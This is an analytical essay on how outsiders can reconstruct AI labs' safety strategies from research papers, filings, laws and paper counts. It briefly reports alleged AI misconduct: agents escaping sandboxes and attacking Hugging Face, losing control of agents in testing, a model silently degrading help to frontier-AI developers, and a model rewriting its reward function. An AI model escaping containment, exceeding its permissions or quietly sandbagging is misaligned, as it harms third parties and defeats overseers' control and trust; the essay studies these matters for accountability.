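# Inferring AI labs' actual safety strategies from their public research output

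## What a lab's safety strategy is and what outsiders can see of it

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three do research on making those systems safe, and publish part of it along with policies, test results and plans. Outsiders have to use this incomplete record to infer how a lab intends to keep its systems safe.

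A *safety strategy* is a lab's plan for making its AI systems safe, specific enough to rule out some future actions. The *stated strategy* is the plan as the lab describes it in public. The *operative strategy* is the plan the lab follows when it makes decisions about staff, computing power and releases. Outsiders have to infer the operative strategy from public evidence, and a written account of that inference is a *reconstruction*.

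### A strategy has to rule something out

The demand that a strategy be specific comes from a forum comment. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, a post from early 2023, summarizes what the company's papers and staff had conveyed to someone deciding whether to join its operations team. One commenter reread the post and realized they still did not know what the strategy was. They wanted Anthropic to state it in a form that either ruled out large parts of what the company might do or required very specific actions, because "a strategy is a special case of a prediction". Knowing a lab's strategy should make its next move less surprising.

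Suppose a lab has a finished model, a rival has just released a better one, and safety check X needs three more weeks. "We take safety seriously" is consistent with releasing the model tomorrow or in a month, so it doesn't help a reader predict which the lab will do. But if the lab has said "We will not release a model before check X is done," releasing it tomorrow would break the lab's plan.

The second sentence can still be useless in practice if outsiders can't see when the check ends. An *indicator* addresses this by restating a promise as a yes-or-no question that outsiders can answer from public evidence, such as "Did the lab publish the result of check X no later than the day of release?"

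Real plan statements tend to fall between the two invented sentences. Anthropic set out its thinking in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). A forum summary, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, lists the four research directions that most excited the company: scaling supervision, mechanistic interpretability, process-oriented learning, and understanding how AI systems learn and generalize. It also says the company aimed to cover a wide range of scenarios, from those where safety turns out to be easy to those where it is extremely difficult. That aim excludes hardly any safety project. The four directions are more informative, since a reader in 2023 could expect papers on them and count the papers later, but they give no way to predict when Anthropic would hold a model back.

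A lab that writes "we currently intend to" is freer to change its mind than one that writes "we will not, unless." An analyst who treats the first wording as the second when reconstructing a lab's strategy will mistake changes of plan for broken promises.

### When the stated and the operative strategy differ

A pending lawsuit illustrates a possible gap between a lab's safety strategy and what outsiders can see of it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the behavior of its agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes (sealed research environments). In July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental models escaped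 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

These are allegations, and OpenAI may rebut them. If they are true, OpenAI's stated strategy was to test dangerous models only in a closed, supervised environment, but its actual strategy was to keep testing while the environment leaked. The assurances were at least specific enough to be shown false, which made it easier to sue OpenAI over them.

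### What safety researchers work on

Much of the labs' published safety research concerns *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted the field into 11 approaches. Five of them come up constantly:

- Learning from human feedback uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it toward outputs that people approve of.
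- Interpretability, in its "mechanistic" form, translates the numbers inside a model into concepts that a human can follow.
- Robustness research improves a model's worst behavior on strange or hostile inputs.
- Evaluations test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, so that the lab can choose safeguards and decide about release.
- *Model organisms* are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study the flaw and its remedies.

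A lab's mix of these is weak evidence of which problems it expects to face. Learning from human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes a chatbot more helpful, so a lab that cared only about sales would fund it too. Papers also show only what the lab chose to release. Delaney and colleagues suggest that labs may hold safety work back because it could help competitors, because it could matter to national security, or because the researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. The *publication rate* for a subject is the share of research effort on it that ends in public work. This rate can vary by subject, because describing a defense against attackers can help the attackers, while most interpretability results are harmless to share.

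### Cheap and costly signals

A statement or action reveals more about the sender's intentions when a sender who didn't mean it would lose more by it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied this idea from international relations to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It calls a statement or action a costly signal if the sender would suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss by backing down, and a cheap signal if not.

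A lab's actions can be better evidence of its commitment to safety than its statements. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be committed to its safety plan or indifferent to it. Both kinds of lab would write "we take safety seriously", so reading that sentence leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If 60 percent of committed labs would delay a profitable release over an unfinished check, but only 10 percent of indifferent labs would, then seeing such a delay raises the odds of commitment to 6 to 1.

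CSET distinguishes four ways for a signal to be costly. A sender *ties its hands* by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. *Sunk costs* are those the sender accepts from the start, such as building large testing facilities. *Installment costs* fall due over time, as with continuing verification. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can earn them back. One of CSET's examples is investment in more interpretable models. Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of sacrifice, since a lab might make the same investment for the return alone. Anthropic decided early on to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and CSET's case study of AI companies counted that decision as an installment cost.

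AI companies had little to lose by breaking the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, because they largely judged for themselves whether they had kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that only the commitment on public reporting gave the public a way to check what a company had done. Meta claimed to have met its commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers disagreed.

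Even a costly signal can lose credibility over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two ways this happens with states, and both also apply to companies. In the power shift problem, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once the sender stands to gain far more by breaking its word. A tied-hands commitment is therefore reassuring only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what even the least scrupulous sender would expect to gain. In the type shift problem, the people who made the promise leave, or stay and come to want something else.

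Outsiders can sometimes anticipate the second problem. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes who controls the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the founders keep control through a special class of share until enough of them have left, and that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust then takes over. A promise Anthropic makes today is therefore largely the founders' promise, and a reader can ask whether the trustees would keep it.

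### The public record

The table lists the main kinds of evidence. A *safety framework* is a lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A *system card* is a lab's report on its tests of a model at release. A *risk report* is a periodic report in which a lab argues how much risk its models pose and why.

| Evidence | Who writes it | For whom | What a false statement costs the writer |
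|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The lab's researchers | Other researchers | Standing in the field, if others cannot repeat the result |
| Blog post | Researchers, communications staff | Customers, recruits, the press | Embarrassment, and a fine in some cases |
| Plan statement | Executives, senior researchers | The public, policymakers, recruits | Little if the plan is vague, reputation if it is specific |
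| Safety framework | Policy, safety and legal staff | Regulators, customers, the public | A fine under California law, and reputation |
| System card | The teams that tested the model | Customers, outside testers, regulators | The same, plus contradiction by anyone who can test the model |
| Risk report | Safety staff | Regulators, outside reviewers, the public | A fine and reputation, though outsiders can check less of it |
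| Job advertisement | Hiring managers, recruiters | Applicants | Time and salary spent on people who find a different job and quit |
| Departure statement | The person leaving | Former colleagues, the press | Personal reputation, possibly a legal dispute |
| Financial filing | Executives, lawyers | Investors, the SEC | Lawsuits by investors, action by the SEC |
| Legal complaint | The lab's opponent | A court | A lost case, and sanctions for baseless claims |

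The fines come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, or about catastrophic risk, which the act defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers any type of document, including blog posts and system cards. Statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

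The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. New York's law has the same cap and will be enforced from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. The fine is negligible next to that sum, so any deterrent effect of these laws must come mostly from the publicity of a case and from what investigators might find. California's suit against OpenAI, judging by its caption, rests on the state's older law of unfair competition and public nuisance.

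A law against false statements may also lead companies to say less. In the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commenter objected that the safest course for a company is now to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers must still publish a framework and release reports, but nothing requires them to give the interviews or write the candid blog posts from which outsiders have learned a good deal. Outsiders also can't see everything the law requires developers to produce. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the cuts, and they send summaries of the risks from models they use only internally to a state office in confidence.

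System cards can still be surprisingly frank. In June 2026, according to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic disclosed in the card for its model Claude Fable that the model's help would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. Users would have had trouble discovering this on their own. Two months earlier, the company had published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld that model from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it to selected partners instead, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*. Withholding a product costs sales, so the decision is better evidence than anything written in the card. But it also advertised how powerful the model was, and outsiders cannot tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up.

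Financial filings carry the heaviest penalties for falsehood. But investors can sue over a danger that a company left out, and hardly ever over one that it exaggerated, so the company risks little by adding warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. It also counts 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, so length alone is poor evidence of unusual danger. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little in the filing about the risks to everyone else.

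Mowshowitz goes further and argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety when it addresses investors. Mills, by contrast, ranks the warnings among the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Both can be right, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic tells other audiences. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but will not slow its frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. This is the most useful passage for reconstructing Anthropic's strategy, and it passes the commenter's test because it rules out a unilateral slowdown. Outsiders could not examine OpenAI's IPO paperwork in the same way in June 2026, when ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the company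 had submitted it confidentially.

People who leave a lab or sue it have different motives from its spokespeople and sometimes have better information. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of serious incidents when they report a danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include journalists or the public, so the best-informed accounts may never reach outside readers. Lawsuits make some of this information public. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No one could have inferred that figure from research papers.

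### Who needs to know, and what a mistake costs

Funders of safety research want to avoid paying for work that the labs will do anyway. Delaney and colleagues wrote their survey to help with this, and add that funders might prefer to support different approaches from the companies' own. A funder who misjudges what the labs are doing will either duplicate their research or leave a gap by assuming that the labs are filling it.

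Job seekers risk years of their careers when they misjudge a lab's strategy. In the comments on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, one reader warned of "safetywashing", in which a company that does harm overall publishes some good alignment work and gains recruits and investment from the reputation. If this is right, good papers don't prove what strategy a lab is following, and a new hire who writes them may be helping a plan they would reject.

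Regulators have legal powers that other outsiders lack, but they often have to guess too. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that this creates a dilemma, because writing rules too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting too long leaves the public exposed.

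Labs also have to infer their rivals' strategies. If Anthropic will slow down only when the whole industry does, its conduct depends on what it believes OpenAI and Google DeepMind would do, and theirs may depend on what they believe about Anthropic. A lab that wrongly expects its rivals to hold back may slow down alone and lose its place at the frontier, while one that wrongly expects them to race will help start a race.

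## Counting and sorting the safety papers a lab publishes

Published papers are the easiest part of a lab's safety work to count. An analyst chooses where to look, decides which papers belong to the lab and which of those are about safety, sorts the safety papers into categories, and computes each category's share. Every step takes judgment, and different choices can change what the lab appears to care about.

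Three studies have counted or sorted the leading labs' safety papers. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach. Strauss, Moure and colleagues, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), compared companies with universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability out of 9,439 on generative AI. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), measured the share of each lab's research that concerns safety and found that Anthropic's share was falling.

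| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 | Up to 2025, from 2016 (OpenAI), 2021 (Anthropic) or 2023 (DeepMind) |
| Organizations | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, Meta, Microsoft, six US universities | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Sources | Lab websites and arXiv | The OpenAlex database, the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI | Two company blogs, DeepMind's index of papers |
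| Who gets credit for a paper | The first author's lab, or the lab whose website carries it | Every author's institution, in proportion | The lab whose website carries it |
| Who sorted the papers | People, with a language model as a check | A language model, after a keyword search | A language model that saw only titles |
| Size | 80 safety papers | 9,439 papers, 1,178 on safety | 378 posts and papers |

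### Where to look

Delaney and colleagues searched the three labs' websites by hand and wrote a program to search arXiv, a server where AI researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. The program kept papers that had certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. An error in the code made it drop relevant papers, so the first version of the study reported only 61, and the corrected total is 80. The study may still contain uncorrected figures, since it counts 19 interpretability papers in one place and 17 in another.

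Even without bugs, a search program finds only papers that match its search terms. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team complained that the dataset lacked about half of the team's work from the period. They listed three missing papers and two more that would count under a broad definition of interpretability. If none of the five was already in the dataset, adding them would raise interpretability's share from 19 of 80 papers (24 percent) to 24 of 85 (28 percent) and make Anthropic look less dominant in the field. The critic also noticed that the dataset included Anthropic's informal progress notes on interpretability, because Anthropic called them papers on its website. The dataset excluded similar notes that DeepMind's team had posted on a forum.

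Academic databases have larger gaps. Strauss and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, which contains no papers from Anthropic. They filled the gap by collecting papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI and reusing part of the earlier 80-paper study's data. The two studies are therefore not independent, and their agreement about these labs is weaker evidence than it seems.

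A single missing paper can make a large difference when the analyst counts citations instead of papers. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations, but their data don't include the final version of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which they say has 13,000. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

Starting from known papers and following their connections to others introduces a different bias. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that grew out of an initial 350, and warns that the result leans toward the topics of those 350. A commenter pointed out that the main gap was work by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and his collaborators, who publish much of their interpretability research on their own website and only some of it on arXiv.

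An analyst can avoid arguments about what counts as a paper by using only work that conferences have accepted. *Whose Safety?* (2026) does this with 69,344 papers from ten major venues. But a lab that prefers blog posts will seem to produce little research by this measure. The study also reports its results by year and venue, not by lab.

### Whose paper it is, and how much it counts

In the 80-paper study, a paper counted as a lab's if it was on the lab's website or if its first author worked there. The first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done most of the work, so checking where that person works is an easy way to identify who led a project. The first-author rule leaves out projects that lab staff joined or advised but did not lead.

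The rule helps explain why the study, surprisingly, found no papers from the three labs on multi-agent safety, which covers risks from AI systems interacting with one another. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it built Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate in groups. Delaney and colleagues explain in a footnote that this work fell outside their dataset because, for example, the first author was from elsewhere, DeepMind's website didn't link to the paper, or the title lacked the right keywords. A reader who saw only the count might have concluded that DeepMind was ignoring the subject.

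The choice of counting rule changes a lab's total as well as its count for a single topic. By one count of the safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, DeepMind led 42 but had at least one author on 107.

Strauss and colleagues instead divide the credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. If two of ten authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI receives 0.2 of a paper, whereas a first-author rule would give it either a whole paper or nothing. Dividing the credit reduces the companies' total from 383 safety papers to 255 and the universities' total from 795 to 438. Because the universities lose proportionally more, the companies' share of the safety papers rises from 33 to 37 percent.

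The name "Google DeepMind" also covers different organizations in the two studies. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues leave out Google Brain's papers from before the merger, while Strauss and colleagues combine DeepMind with the rest of Google throughout. The second approach makes DeepMind look much larger and includes research that its leaders did not direct.

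Dividing credit among institutions does not measure effort. Suppose a lab publishes one interpretability paper by 30 of its staff and four short notes on evaluations by two staff each. Interpretability makes up 20 percent of the publications (one of five), but 79 percent of the work (30 of 38 units) if every author counts as one unit. The higher figure is probably closer to how the lab uses its people, but it is too high if many of the 30 authors contributed only a few days. Neither the three studies nor the newer count described below weights papers by staff time or computing power, which the labs rarely disclose for individual projects.

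### What counts as safety

The 80-paper study covers "safe AI development", which means developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. That excludes research on fixing systems already in use, technical tools for regulators, and making the rest of society more resilient to AI. It also excludes some work that sounds relevant. For example, Delaney and colleagues counted papers on making a trained model unlearn dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon, but not papers on making it unlearn an individual's personal data.

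Strauss and colleagues use a much broader definition that covers a model's whole life cycle, including its effects after release. They kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "privacy", "fairness", "evaluation" or "benchmarking", which removed about half the pool. They then used a language model to check whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability, which removed roughly two-thirds of them. The paper names different OpenAI models for this step in different places, so nobody could repeat it exactly.

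A broad definition of a safety paper favors labs that do a lot of testing for commercial reasons. A benchmark that measures how often a model makes mistakes is useful to customers whether or not anyone at the lab worries about catastrophe. A narrow definition can leave out most of what a lab does to protect its current users, but it is more useful for reconstructing a plan to handle extreme risks, as long as the analyst doesn't treat the excluded work as if the lab had never done it.

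Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between safety and ethics. Strauss and colleagues count ethics and bias as one of eight categories of safety research, and find that companies now give it little attention compared with universities. *Whose Safety?* measures safety research and ethics research separately. If a company moved ten researchers from bias to interpretability, its safety output would stay the same under the first scheme and grow under the second.

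### Sorting papers into categories

Delaney and colleagues read the title and abstract of each of the 80 papers they had collected and assigned the paper to the category that fitted best. The table shows the combined results for all three labs.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
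| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into human concepts | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improve a model's worst behavior on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts by models to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report accurately what they believe | 3 | 4% |
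| Safety by design | Build systems on safer foundations than today's | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build flawed models in order to study the flaws | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The order at the top of this table is fairly secure, because human feedback leads interpretability by 12 papers and a few sorting mistakes would not change that. The shares at the bottom are fragile because each paper accounts for 1.25 percentage points. For instance, the study's discussion of power-seeking includes an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, the formula that scores its behavior in training. By the study's own account, this overlaps with work on model organisms. Moving one such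 paper would double the share of model organisms and cut the share of power-seeking by a third.

Much of this fragility comes from the rule of one category per paper. The rule makes the shares add up to 100 percent, but it hides work that serves two purposes. A team might build a deceptive model and then use interpretability tools to find the deception. If an analyst files the paper under interpretability, the table won't show the lab's interest in model organisms. Allowing several labels per paper is better for finding out whether a lab works on a subject at all, though the shares will then add up to more than 100 percent.

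People and language models also sometimes disagree about which category fits a paper best. In the 80-paper study, a language model chose "interpretability" for a paper on how to recognize an agent, and the researchers moved it to "safety by design."

Category boundaries can change the reported percentages even when everyone agrees about the papers. Strauss and colleagues use a single category for alignment before release, which includes deception and power-seeking. If an analyst applied that definition to the table above, human feedback, power-seeking, honest AI and model organisms would probably merge into one category with 38 of the 80 papers, or 48 percent. A reader could report from the same papers either that labs put 39 percent of their safety papers into human feedback or that they put nearly half into alignment.

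The table also pools three labs, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the interpretability papers and suggest that the emphasis on interpretability may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than the incentives of AI companies in general. Inferring OpenAI's strategy from the pooled figure of 24 percent would therefore attribute Anthropic's interests to OpenAI. Splitting the data by lab solves this problem but leaves an average of fewer than 30 papers per lab, spread over 11 categories.

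### What the share is a share of

The studies calculate percentages from different totals. The 39 percent for human feedback is a share of safety papers, so it would be the same whether the labs devoted almost none or almost all of their research to safety. To find out how much a lab cares about safety relative to its other research, an analyst has to count the other research too.

One table in Strauss and colleagues' count of safety papers is easy to misread. Its "All Generative AI" row lists 2,157 papers for companies and 6,104 for universities, which add up to 8,261 rather than the full 9,439. The difference is 1,178, exactly the number of safety papers, so the row evidently leaves them out. The companies' safety share is therefore 383 out of 2,540, or 15 percent, not the 18 percent found by dividing 383 by 2,157. The text also gives shares adjusted for authorship, which are 16 percent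 for companies and 12 percent for universities. By this measure, companies devote somewhat more of their published AI research to safety than leading universities do, though part of the gap may come from the testing that companies need for their products.

The study claims that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers address high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These are shares of all generative AI research, not just safety research. The study counted the high-stakes papers with a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts, using "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician" as its terms for medicine. A paper about patients that used none of these words would not count. The true company figure is probably higher than 4 percent, but it would have to be several times higher to undermine the claim that companies publish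 little on how their products affect people.

### Did Anthropic's share of safety research fall?

Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. Finke then used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each lab's results over time. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, while Anthropic's showed what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023.

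Titles are weak evidence of what a paper is about. "Putting up Bumpers" is an Anthropic post on catching misaligned models, but nothing in the title indicates that. Rounding a classifier's probabilities to yes or no then discards the uncertainty. If three titles each have a 45 percent chance of being about safety, the best guess is that one or two of them are, but rounding gives zero.

The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so in an average year one misread title would move its share by 17 percentage points. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, so the same mistake would move its share by about six points in an average year. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the three labs overlap or nearly do, which makes any ranking of the labs doubtful. These intervals reflect only chance variation, not errors in which posts Finke collected.

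That appears to have happened with Anthropic. A commenter pointed out that the analysis had not covered the company's separate alignment blog, where it publishes much of its safety work, and used Claude to list 15 examples. A few are announcements or instructions, but most report research, including "Subliminal Learning", "Inoculation Prompting" and the findings of a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. Most of these posts date from 2025, so leaving them out lowers the end of Anthropic's curve much more than the beginning. A lab that moved its safety posts to a new blog would show the same decline even if its research had not changed.

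Another critic objected to the figures for DeepMind, which does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini language models. Labs publish such work freely because it reveals little to competitors. These papers raise DeepMind's total paper count, which makes its safety share look low next to those of companies that do little science. Finke had already warned that an entry in a paper index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and thought that DeepMind's share best reflected how researchers spend their time.

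The two errors affect different labs, and correcting only one can make a ranking worse. In an example with invented numbers, Lab A has a main blog with 80 posts, 32 of them about safety, and a separate alignment blog with 20 posts, all about safety. Lab B has an index of 240 papers, 72 of them about safety and 120 about biology, weather and other sciences.

| Data used | Lab A's safety share | Lab B's safety share | Lab with the higher share |
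|---|---|---|---|
| Main blog and full index | 32 of 80 = 40% | 72 of 240 = 30% | A |
| Lab A's alignment blog added | 52 of 100 = 52% | 72 of 240 = 30% | A |
| Lab B's science papers also removed | 52 of 100 = 52% | 72 of 120 = 60% | B |

Adding the missing blog and removing the science papers puts Lab B ahead by 8 points. An analyst who only added the blog would instead see Lab A's lead grow from 10 points to 22 and feel more confident in it.

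The analyst should remove them to learn how Lab B divides its work on language models, but keep them to learn how the lab spends its whole research budget. For a fair comparison, the analyst should also search for Lab B's informal posts, since Lab A's count now includes 20 of its own. Labs publish little of the work that makes frontier models more capable, so even after both corrections the analyst won't know a lab's total research on those models, which is the denominator that matters most for its strategy.

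### Counts up to 2026

Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* as a much better source, and its latest edition (2026) offers a partial check on the supposed decline. It grades nine AI companies and lists their publications on extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added more companies. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations, and model cards (documents that describe a released model).

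| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Anthropic's count of safety papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, while its safety share was supposedly falling. Both can be true if the company's other publications grew even faster, and Finke allows for this, suggesting that the people behind products such as Claude Code may have become more vocal. But the count does show that Anthropic was not publishing less safety research. The field as a whole was also growing, though considerably more slowly than Anthropic's safety output. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 3,218 papers in 2023 and 5,286 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?*, an increase of 64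 percent.

DeepMind shows the opposite pattern. Its count of safety papers fell from 13 to 9, while its safety share seemed to rise slightly. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in DeepMind's generative AI publications between 2023 and 2024. When a lab publishes less of everything else, its safety share can rise without more safety work.

The list's compilers changed in mid-2025, so a jump or dip in the counts after that may reflect a new person's judgment. A major paper counts the same as a minor one. The counts also aren't adjusted for company size, so a large company and a small one with equal counts may devote very different shares of their effort to safety.

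The other four companies in the index, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai, have no publications on the list. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a safety center with more than ten full-time technical staff who work on preventing jailbreaks and building safety classifiers, which a reader couldn't learn from its papers.

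## Allowing for the research a lab does not publish

Counting a lab's papers by subject shows how it divides its published work. To estimate how it divides its effort, an analyst also needs to know what share of its work on each subject the lab publishes, and labs don't report that. A simple model shows how wrong the estimate can be without those shares, and what an analyst can still conclude.

### How publication rates change the picture

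Suppose a lab puts a share eᵢ of its safety effort into approach i, and its publication rate for that approach is pᵢ. The approach's share of the lab's published work, sᵢ, is then

sᵢ = eᵢpᵢ / (e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ)

The numerator is the published effort on approach i, and the denominator is the published effort on all n approaches. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical lab.

| Approach | Share of effort | Publication rate | Share of published work | Possible share of effort, if rates differ at most sixfold |
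|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses against misuse | 50% | 10% | 16% | 3 to 54% |
| Interpretability | 30% | 60% | 58% | 19 to 89% |
| Evaluations | 20% | 40% | 26% | 5 to 68% |

Half of this lab's effort goes into defenses against misuse, but it publishes little of that work because attackers could learn from it. Someone who read only the papers would therefore conclude that the lab cares most about interpretability and least about misuse.

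Reading more carefully would not correct the mistake from the papers alone, because many combinations of effort and publication rate produce the same papers. If the lab published the same fraction of its work in every area, its effort would be split 16, 58 and 26 percent, like its papers. If it put 80 percent of its effort into misuse and 10 percent into each of the other two areas, publication rates of 2, 58 and 26 percent would produce the same split of papers.

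An analyst can make progress by assuming a limit on how much the rates differ. For any two approaches, the formula gives

s₁/s₂ = (e₁/e₂) × (p₁/p₂)

In the example, the observed odds of interpretability to misuse are 58 to 16, or about 3.6 to 1. If neither publication rate is more than six times the other, the true odds lie between 3.6 ÷ 6 = 0.6 and 3.6 × 6 = 21.6. The invented lab's true odds are 30 to 50, or 0.6, which is the bottom of that range. The last column of the table shows the ranges when the same limit applies to all three approaches at once. They are so wide that any of the three could be the lab's largest.

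A ranking of two approaches is reliable only if the ratio of their paper counts exceeds the largest plausible ratio of their publication rates. The 80-paper count included 31 papers on human feedback and 19 on interpretability. If the labs were 1.7 times as likely to publish human-feedback work as interpretability work, they were putting slightly more effort into interpretability. There were only 3 papers on power-seeking, so human feedback would still rank above it even if the labs were six times as likely to publish human-feedback work.

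Changes over time are easier to interpret than levels. If a lab's publication rates stay the same, they cancel out when an analyst compares one year with another, so the analyst doesn't need to know them. If the observed odds double, the true odds have doubled too. The comparison fails if the lab changes its publication policy between the two years, as Google DeepMind reportedly did.

### What a lack of papers is worth

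When a lab has published nothing on a subject, the analyst has to decide whether it is doing no work or just not publishing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the lab works on the subject, and a year then passes without a paper. A lab that does no such work would certainly publish nothing. If q is the chance that a lab doing the work would publish something within the year, then the probability that the lab is working on it falls to

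0.5(1 − q) / (0.5(1 − q) + 0.5)

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a lab is working on a subject, and the lab then publishes nothing on it for a year. Let q be the chance that the lab would have published something on the subject that year if it were working on it. If q is 30 percent, the analyst's estimate falls only to 41 percent, so the analyst has learned very little from the lack of papers. If q is 90 percent, the estimate falls to 9 percent, and the analyst can be fairly confident that the lab isn't working on the subject.

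The value of q depends on the program's size as well as the lab's openness, because a few people's work is much easier to hide than a major effort. If each project has an independent 10 percent chance of producing a paper in a given year, a program of five projects has a 41 percent chance of producing at least one, and a program of twenty has an 88 percent chance. A year without papers would lower the analyst's estimate that the program exists from 50 to 37 percent for the small program, and to 11 percent for the large one.

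Several years without papers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests, because the policy that blocked a paper in one year will probably block it in the next. If q is 30 percent and the years are independent, three years without papers reduce the probability to 26 percent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the lab forbids all papers on the subject, and that q is 60 percent if it does not. The average q is still 30 percent, but three years without papers reduce the probability only to 35 percent, and further years can never bring it below a third.

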